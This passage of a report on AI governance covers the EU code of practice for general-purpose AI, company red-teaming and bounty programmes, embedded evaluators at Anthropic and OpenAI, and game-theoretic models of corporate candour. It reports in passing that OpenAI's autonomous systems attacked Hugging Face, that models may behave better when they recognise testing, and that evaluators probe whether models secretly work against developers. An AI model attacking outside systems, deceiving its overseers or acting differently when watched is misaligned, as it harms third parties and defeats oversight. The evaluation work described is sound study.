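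The same correspondence suggests that people were losing interest or giving up. The Commission held about 229 general comment forms on the second draft and 158 on the third. Some groups, including Reporters Without Borders, had walked out by then. Others may have had less time or fewer objections, but the totals do not show who stopped commenting.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". By headcount it was right, since providers made up roughly one in twelve of the approved organisations. In a plenary where votes decide which questions the chairs hear, several hundred other organisations could easily outvote about thirty companies, which is a decent argument for giving the companies a separate meeting. But the chairs decided what went into the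 text without a vote, so time with them probably mattered more than numbers on a call.

When the campaigners' report came out, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). He may have meant the plenaries, working groups and surveys, which were open to all participants. But the Commission described the provider workshops on its own page as an addition to these.

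After March 2025 the differences in access seem to have grown. Torchio and Goodgeri report that, according to experts in the working groups, the Commission was open at first but became much less so around the time of the third draft. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading US companies had had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that follows the Act closely. Both wanted a strong code. Five members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in July. Their letter, quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant late changes when most providers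 had "reportedly received the full text".

### Two provisions, four texts

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that this access had weakened the code, citing mainly the differences between the second and third drafts. It published its report more than two months before the final text came out, so the report could not show which of those changes lasted. The table tracks two of the most disputed provisions through to the final text.

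| Text | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright in datasets from third parties |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | On the list of systemic risks | Copyright due diligence |
| Second draft | One of five risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Obtain assurances and test whether they are plausible, or examine samples |
| Third draft | On an optional list | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers obeyed site owners' instructions |
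| Final text | An example to draw on when compiling a list of possible risks | No check |

Discrimination by a general-purpose model matters because many other products may depend on that model. If a model tends to rate job applicants from one ethnic group lower, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same. The second draft gave a nearly identical example and would have required all providers of the most advanced models to assess the risk. The third draft made this assessment optional, though Torchio and Goodgeri blame the second.

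The drafters argued that other laws, including the EU's data protection law and the rest of the AI Act, dealt better with the risks they moved to the optional list. The Act's definition of systemic risk also gave them a basis for the move, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler software can discriminate too. Google and Microsoft had asked for the same move in confidential papers to national governments.

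*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), made two main objections. First, other legal protections leave gaps. Many of those in the AI Act bind whoever builds a product on top of a model, and that company may be unable to fix a bias inside the model. Second, more advanced models can be worse. CDT pointed to research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. It also noted that the AI Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks, so the law gives some support to both sides.

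The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For anything else, signatories list possible risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, then decide which are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, which is more than the third draft's "optional" label implied, but it can stop there if it concludes that the risk is not systemic. In practice the four named risks still form an upper tier, although Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the end of the two-tier list.

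The copyright provision concerns data that a model provider gets from someone else. Suppose a novelist has told AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay off her website, but a data broker copies her book anyway and sells it in a dataset of thousands of books. The second draft would have required a provider buying the dataset to ask the broker about copyright and lawful access and judge whether the answers were believable. If they weren't good enough, the provider would have had to examine random samples, but not every book. The third draft would have required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the broker's crawlers obeyed robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what to avoid. The provider could do this by looking at the broker's website.

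The final code drops the requirement that providers ask about material scraped by third parties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) states only that copyright law still applies to such material. A novelist can still sue, but she first has to find out that her book was in the dataset. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes final draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the deletion a practical blind spot for rights holders.

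Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the third draft's weaker wording to lobbying by technology companies. The chair gave a broader reason for considering deleting the measure. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, he said at the last plenary that every category of stakeholder had criticised it. They may well have, but probably for opposite reasons. Providers who found the measure too burdensome would want it deleted, unlike authors who found it too weak.

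In other respects the final copyright chapter was stricter than the third draft. The third draft had asked providers to make "reasonable efforts" to keep their crawlers off piracy sites and to stop models from reproducing protected works. Providers now commit to exclude those sites and to put technical safeguards against reproduction in place. *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, found that many of the final changes favoured rights holders. The final text also met Corporate Europe Observatory's objection to the third draft's weaker wording on outputs. The group had also suggested that the third draft dropped the ban on using models to infringe copyright, but the draft kept the ban except for open-source models.

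Outside copyright, the results were mixed too. The final safety chapter dropped the second draft's commitment on protecting whistleblowers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs cited legal constraints on the code in general and urged the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel. Industry lost on outside evaluation. In spring 2025, the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, on a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, objected that the Act's negotiators had already rejected mandatory external assessments. The final code still requires them for new models in the most advanced class, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

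### The power to refuse

The main case for the separate workshops is that the code was written for the model providers. They would have to run the tests, knew what the tests would cost, and could refuse to sign. The Disruptive Competition Project argued that if the code demanded more than the Act, companies that signed would be worse off than those that didn't, so few would sign. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society. Even a campaigner who complained about the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

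Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was giving too much weight to companies' threats not to sign the code. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and prove by other means that it does. The Commission can also make the code generally valid across the EU without any company's consent. In their view, officials had started to measure success by signatures, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, five months before the text was final.

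The providers' importance is a good reason to meet them separately, but not to withhold the minutes from everyone else. If the companies discussed trade secrets or security weaknesses, the AI Office could have removed those passages. The writers' council could have used even a short summary to answer the companies' objections to the dataset check before the drafters dropped it.

In July 2025 the AI Office planned another workshop for companies, on the final code and the "benefits of signing", according to Kroet's *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*. The Office also offered signatories a more lenient first year. By August 2026, 21 companies had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must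 show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. Neither are Apple and Hugging Face, which were reportedly invited to the workshops, though a company may not have signed because it doesn't think the duties apply to it.

Google and Microsoft signed after months of criticising the drafts. The concessions may have persuaded them, or they might have signed even a stricter code for legal certainty and an easier first year. Only their internal papers could show which. Meta's refusal is easier to interpret, because the company objected to the second draft and still refused to sign after the drafters removed the dataset check and reduced the duty on discrimination.

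The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently, which gives them another channel to the Office. Its rules and membership are public. By the time the code is reviewed, which is due by 2027, the signatories will have been discussing it with the Office for some time, while campaign groups and authors will need a new invitation. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended reviews about every two years with input from interested parties, but did not think each had to be as thorough as the first drafting.

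Torchio and Goodgeri concluded that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully, although it became less open towards the end. They asked it to write general rules for drafting codes, with more transparency and fairer representation. They saw the Commission's next code, on transparent AI systems, as an early chance to improve the procedure, and expected it to follow a similar format.

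## How AI companies gather outside views

The code of practice commits its signatories to have outsiders evaluate their most advanced new models, with some exceptions. AI companies had already been inviting outsiders to test their products for years, and they still mostly do so on terms they write themselves. No equivalent of the Administrative Procedure Act covers these invitations. The company decides who takes part, whether to pay them, what they must keep secret and who controls what gets published, and it usually does not promise to act on the results.

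Governments have encouraged AI companies to gather outside views without supervising how they do it. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing by outside red teams and rewards for people who report weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would score as badly as one that doesn't test. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart because the White House had set up no way to check, and they recommended that future commitments include one.

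### Red-team calls

In September 2023 OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts it could ask to look for faults in its models. Anyone could apply until 1 December. OpenAI wanted people who knew about subjects such as chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics, and it did not require experience with AI. It chose the members and which of them to contact for each project, so a member might not hear from it for months. Members could give as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI paid them for the time they spent on a project.

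The testers worked under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI decided what to publish, often as a short passage in a system card, the report it releases with a new model. It did not promise to fix what they found or to delay a release until it had. If one of Calder's engineers had joined and demonstrated the hidden-text trick, he might have recognised his finding in a system card months later, but he would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell the journalist it was his.

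A month before OpenAI's call, the organisers of a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, let in anyone who turned up. With White House support, three groups (AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence) persuaded companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to supply eight language models. Participants had 50 minutes on the organisers' laptops and chose from 21 challenges, on topics from misinformation to human rights. Over three days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. They were volunteers, and the best performers won graphics cards.

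The organisers hid the models' names from participants, and the results they published in 2024 did not link failures to particular companies. This anonymity probably helped to get so many competitors to take part, but it also meant that customers and officials who read the results could not ask any one company about its own results. The companies could choose whether to study the conversations and improve their models.

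Since then, companies have relied more on rewards for specific findings, on terms that vary with the model. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a successful attack on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online. It vetted applicants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements covering everything they tried. A few weeks later it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding faults in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. That contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and was open to anyone, and OpenAI planned to publish a set of the confirmed findings. The difference makes sense because a company can repair a model on its own servers while the fault is still secret, but it can't recall copies of gpt-oss, so people who use them need to know about the fault.

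In 2026 OpenAI added a standing bounty for safety problems. Traditional bounties cover software flaws such as data leaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the new one gives people a separate public channel for reporting risks that come from a model's behaviour and its interactions with other websites and tools. For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, treats it as confidential, and asks the sender not to publicise the details while it works on a fix.

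Bounties suit people who have found something the company already considers a fault. A biologist who thinks OpenAI should not release a model at all, or should consult biologists first, has nothing to submit. She would have to write to a newspaper or wait for a request for information (RFI).

### Public input on how models should behave

Companies have occasionally asked the general public what a model should do. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic was then training its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Its employees had written the list, drawing on sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights. The experiment tested the effect of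 having the public write it instead.

A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults for the study, chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region. They used Polis, an online tool where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each, so most voted on only a small part of the list. Even so, Polis could group them by how they voted. It found two groups, which disagreed sharply on some questions, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, but agreed on most.

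To turn the votes into a constitution, the researchers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to act on, merged duplicates, and kept those that both groups supported. They rewrote the remaining statements in a form usable for training a model, such as an instruction to choose the answer with the most balanced information. The public's constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and the researchers estimated that about half of its ideas overlapped with the company's. Compared with Anthropic's principles, the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

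Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, users found them equally helpful, and their answers leaned the same way politically. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's list showed less bias in all nine categories. Anthropic kept its own list but said, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, that it had added one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. It has since dropped the list format, and in January 2026 it published a long prose constitution written mainly by its staff.

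A drawback of keeping only what both groups supported is that the constitution left out the questions that divided Americans, and Anthropic went on answering those itself.

In 2025, OpenAI used a different method to gather views on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, a small sample for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Participants read prompts on which people's values differ, ranked several possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They didn't see the Model Spec or propose rules. OpenAI also had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and looked for where the two rankings differed.

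The rankings mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted possible changes to the document and decided whether to adopt, postpone or reject each one. It adopted several clarifications. It rejected a proposal to let its models write political material tailored to particular groups, citing the risk of large-scale persuasion, and postponed one to let adults request erotica, saying it agreed in principle but had more work to do first. It also released the survey data so other researchers could repeat the comparison.

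Both exercises improved on the AI Action Plan docket, which mostly drew individuals writing about copyright, by recruiting people who would never have written in. But the companies also decided what participants could discuss. Illustrators wrote to the White House about whether a company may train on their drawings, and a person ranking four chatbot answers can't raise that question. Neither company asked how fast it should develop new models or whether outsiders should be able to stop a release.

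### Embedded evaluators

Some testing organisations have much closer access to a company's work than the public does. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures how capable and dangerous advanced models are, and Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers. Until 2026 they mostly tested models under contract, shortly before release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved anything they wanted to publish, checking for both accuracy and confidentiality. The contracts classed their own terms as confidential, along with anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model. OpenAI offered all the testers payment, in money or in free use of its models, and promised that payment would never depend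 on the results, but some declined it. METR has long refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how much harm a malicious user could do by retraining the model. It revised the method in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. An agency that issues a request for information (RFI) doesn't have to do any of that.

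OpenAI controlled the schedule for outside testing. Metr had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI reported that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidate.

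By 2026 the testers' main complaint had shifted from too little time to too little access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model misses a great deal. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a model that works against its developers could do damage in that time. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that testers can't learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research would gain from a market for embedded evaluators, which it acknowledged it was preparing to enter, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

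In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research used the attack as its example of a failure that began too early in development for final testing to catch. That September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

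Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. It compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

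Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and can order a bank to change what it does, METR's staff are there by invitation and can only report. But METR publishes its findings, whereas examiners' findings are mostly secret by law.

Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, and with Accenture, the consultancy that owns one of the Commission's contractors on the code of practice. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess, which includes holding no shares in it.

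METR had already been reviewing, on weaker terms, the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. METR had agreed to one review, published on 20 October, before the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes after reading Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

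These earlier reviews also affected what Anthropic wrote. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and the second took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR expected the company to revise its public report accordingly, and said it would publish another review if anything in the revisions changed its opinion.

The first large product of the new access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI systems that build better AI systems could improve faster than people can check them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty,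 that AI accounted for most of the speedup.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR used its right to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's power to redact also looks wider here than the mention of predefined categories suggests, since METR described it as a right to redact "any non-public information" in the post.

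METR's access to the private version of an Anthropic report brought out a detail that no public docket would have. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary for an AI consultancy, compares the public and private accounts. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

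If the 1.97 figure is right, the public statement was true, but its readers would have come away with a different impression from someone who had seen the figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. To its credit, Anthropic allowed the private estimates to be published, though it could have tried to keep them out of print.

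### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme, called "embedded assessments", on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own scope. Among them, Apollo Research is looking into whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, and has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

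Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is unusual in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Even so, the possibility that OpenAI might one day buy it puts Goodfire in a different position from a non-profit.

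The evaluators have published enough detail to compare three of the arrangements. The Apollo Research terms come partly from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the Transluce terms from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December 2026 |
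| Access | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information in sensitive categories; the company decides what qualifies | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
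| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether the conclusions depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

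OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive item in the table. Transluce will see at least one such model, and the case for embedding evaluators rests heavily on the danger of models that a company uses before outsiders know they exist. If Transluce finds a serious problem in that model, it can tell OpenAI but cannot publish the finding. It will, however, give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

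Apollo Research's rule on conversations would matter most to an employee with a complaint. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If she does, Apollo Research can look for the gap in the records, or ask OpenAI to confirm it and report any refusal. But if she is not on the list of approved contacts, Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, and she may decide to say nothing.

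Sydney Von Arx, who is outside the programme and founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to staff who were not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that it was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

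Transluce acknowledged in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's. That is less than Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, though he welcomed the programme and thought the evaluators were well chosen. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

### Secrecy and the evaluators' answer to it

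Both companies have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic argues that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that some, such as its training methods and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It has a further reason not to publish exactly how AI speeds up its research, because competitors could copy the methods, which would accelerate the race that worries METR. The same information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive influenced a given redaction.

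The evaluators mostly accept redaction but have negotiated the right to describe it, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, even the terms were confidential. Now a reader can at least learn that evidence is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it. METR had a similar understanding when it assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with an assurance that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

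Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubts that this is enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, so evaluators have to use judgment. If the evidence is secret, other researchers can't see how evaluators reached their judgments, and the field doesn't learn how to make better ones. The November assessment partly supports her. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust one group's interpretation of evidence that the group itself found ambiguous.

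According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. None of the published terms gives a second evaluator the right to repeat the first one's work.

The most direct challenge to the secrecy has come from the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November assessment and the basis for the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial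 secrets, but did not see why a parliamentary committee could not read them in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

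## Whether organisations say different things in public and in private

Byrne's offer to read METR's evidence in confidence relies on the old belief that people will tell a few trusted listeners what they won't say publicly. Meade and Stasavage, summarising their research on committees, recall that James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution. A company that talks privately can admit that a safeguard often fails, or name the rule it would settle for, without telling its competitors. If it has to say everything in public, it may take a hard position and stick to it.

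Many political theorists expect publicity to replace threats and deals with arguments about the common good. A firm can privately tell an official that it will move its laboratory unless it gets an exemption, but in public it has to give a reason that strangers might accept.

The political scientist Daniel Naurin, in *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?*, traces the disagreement to different assumptions about who is listening. Theorists of open debate imagine an audience of citizens who want to hear reasons, while negotiation theorists imagine constituents who have already decided what they want and are checking whether their representative fights for it. A trade association that posts a letter in a docket has both audiences at once, because citizens and the member companies that fund the association can all read it.

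### One company with two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models when a speaker will tell two listeners the truth. The speaker knows a fact that the listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, and the better choice depends on the fact. The speaker cares what both of them do. His statements are "cheap talk", meaning that making them has no direct consequences for him and nobody can check them. He also has no reputation to protect, so he is honest only when honesty benefits him immediately.

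Suppose an AI company knows whether its model has a hazard, but the regulator and the investors don't. For each audience, one number can describe how much the company gains if that audience believes the truth rather than its opposite. The company wants the audience to know the truth if the number is positive, and would rather mislead it if the number is negative.

In an invented example, a company gains 2 if there is a hazard and the regulator knows about it, perhaps because officials will help to contain it. If there is no hazard, the company gains 3 if the regulator knows that, because officials then leave the company alone. The company benefits from the regulator knowing the truth in both cases, so it tells the truth in private, and a regulator who understands the company's position can believe it.

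Investors, by contrast, sell their shares if they learn of a hazard, and the company loses 5. If they learn that there is none, the company gains 4. A company will therefore tell investors that it has no hazard whether or not it has one, so investors learn nothing from the denial.

Suppose the company must make one statement to everybody. It adds the two numbers, and if there is a hazard the total is −3, so it denies the hazard in public. The regulator could have learned the truth in a private meeting, but it learns as little from the public statement as the investors do. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the presence of one audience ruins honest communication with the other. Their example is a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

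With different numbers, public statements can work better than private ones. Suppose the regulator would restrict the product if it knew of a hazard, which would cost the company 2. Customers who knew of the hazard would use the product carefully and have fewer accidents that the company must pay for, saving it 5. In private, the company would tell the regulator that the product was safe whether or not it was, so the regulator would learn nothing from the assurance. In public, the company can't mislead the regulator without also misleading its customers, which would lose it more than it gained, so the regulator can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

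| Example | Audience | Company's gain from the truth if there is a hazard | Company's gain from the truth if there is no hazard | Can the audience believe the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion | Regulator, in private | +2 | +3 | Yes |
| | Investors, in private | −5 | +4 | No |
| | Both, in public | −3 | +7 | No |
| One-sided discipline | Regulator, in private | −2 | +3 | No |
| | Customers, in private | +5 | +1 | Yes |
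| | Both, in public | +3 | +4 | Yes |

Both audiences may also be able to believe the company in public when neither could in private. This happens when the company is tempted to lie to them in opposite directions. Farrell and Gibbons mention a firm that wants its lenders to think it is rich and its trade union to think it is poor. An AI company might similarly want officials to think that a safety test is expensive and investors to think that it is cheap. Suppose that, compared with lying, telling the truth about an expensive test is worth 4 to the company with officials and −2 with investors, while telling the truth about a cheap test is worth −1 with officials and 3 with investors. In private, the company would lie to investors about an expensive test and to officials about a cheap one. In public, telling the truth is worth 2 in either case, so the company tells it.

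The company might still prefer to say nothing. If officials already assume the test is expensive and investors already assume it is cheap, silence leaves both beliefs in place. The company then gets a payoff of 4 if the test is expensive and 3 if it is cheap, compared with only 2 for honesty. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to avoid public statements, though he might willingly make meaningless ones in private. A company willing to discuss its costs with each audience separately, but never with both together, may be in this position.

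In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together, which favours publicity in general. But this result may depend on how simple the model is. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) gives the speaker three possible types instead of two and finds cases where information passes in private but no public statement is credible. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tests games of this kind in a laboratory. Participants passed on more information when the theory allowed an honest outcome, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first.

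The model's assumptions fit AI policy imperfectly. Officials can check some statements, and a company that lies to a US agency may commit a crime. It will also probably need to work with the same officials again next year. Companies are therefore likely to be more truthful in private than the model implies. These pressures work less well against omissions, which the model leaves out because its speaker knows only one fact. The model also assumes that what a company says privately stays private, but a company that expects an access-to-documents request may write to an official much as it would write to a newspaper.

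### Lobbyists in private

Naurin tested the two theories on business lobbyists, reasoning that if publicity could civilise anybody's behaviour, it should do so for people who normally think in market terms. He compared the EU with Sweden, where the public can read almost any document held by government agencies. According to the summary of his 2007 book, Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would act in particular scenarios, and compared their answers with lobbying letters that had previously been confidential. He carried out about 30 face-to-face interviews for the doctoral research behind the book.

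Naurin (2007), in *Backstage behaviour?*, found that industry lobbyists stressed their own group's selfish interests more in public than in private, as negotiation theory predicts. But even in the most secretive meetings, lobbyists succeeded by giving arguments, not by making threats and offers, which negotiation theory doesn't predict. He concludes that the theory of open debate is needed to explain what lobbyists do in private. He also argued, in the subtitle of his dissertation, that more openness in the EU would "not make lobbyists behave any better than they already do".

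A plausible explanation for both findings is that public and private letters have different readers. A lobbyist's members read the public letter and want to see that the lobbyist they pay is fighting for them. An official reading the private letter has to defend any decision to colleagues and ministers, and can't do that by citing a company's wish for more profit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce may therefore have sounded more demanding in its letters to Colorado than it would have in private with the attorney general's staff. The broadcasters who privately told the Federal Communications Commission in the 1970s which rules they "could live with" fit the same pattern.

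But Naurin measured what kind of argument a lobbyist used, which is only part of candour. A lobbyist can appeal to the public interest throughout a private letter and still give a false estimate of costs. Consultants may also flatter themselves when they describe what they would do in a scenario. Naurin was unsure whether his findings applied to politicians and others who aren't lobbyists. He also pointed out that lobbyists and officials don't make the decision in their conversations, so his study couldn't show whether secrecy makes it easier to reach agreement.

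Naurin also raised the possibility that officials and companies may respond to proposals to publish more by moving the real conversation somewhere else. Critics of Sweden's openness rules complain that civil servants talk more and write less because almost anything on paper becomes public, which leaves historians with poorer archives. When the EU's Council of Ministers began opening its meetings, Margot Wallström, then vice-president of the Commission, said that the important compromises had moved to lunches and dinners: "We are gaining weight!" When Naurin wrote, nobody had studied this shift systematically. If it is common, rules that require officials to publish every letter could leave journalists with less to read than they have now.

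### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

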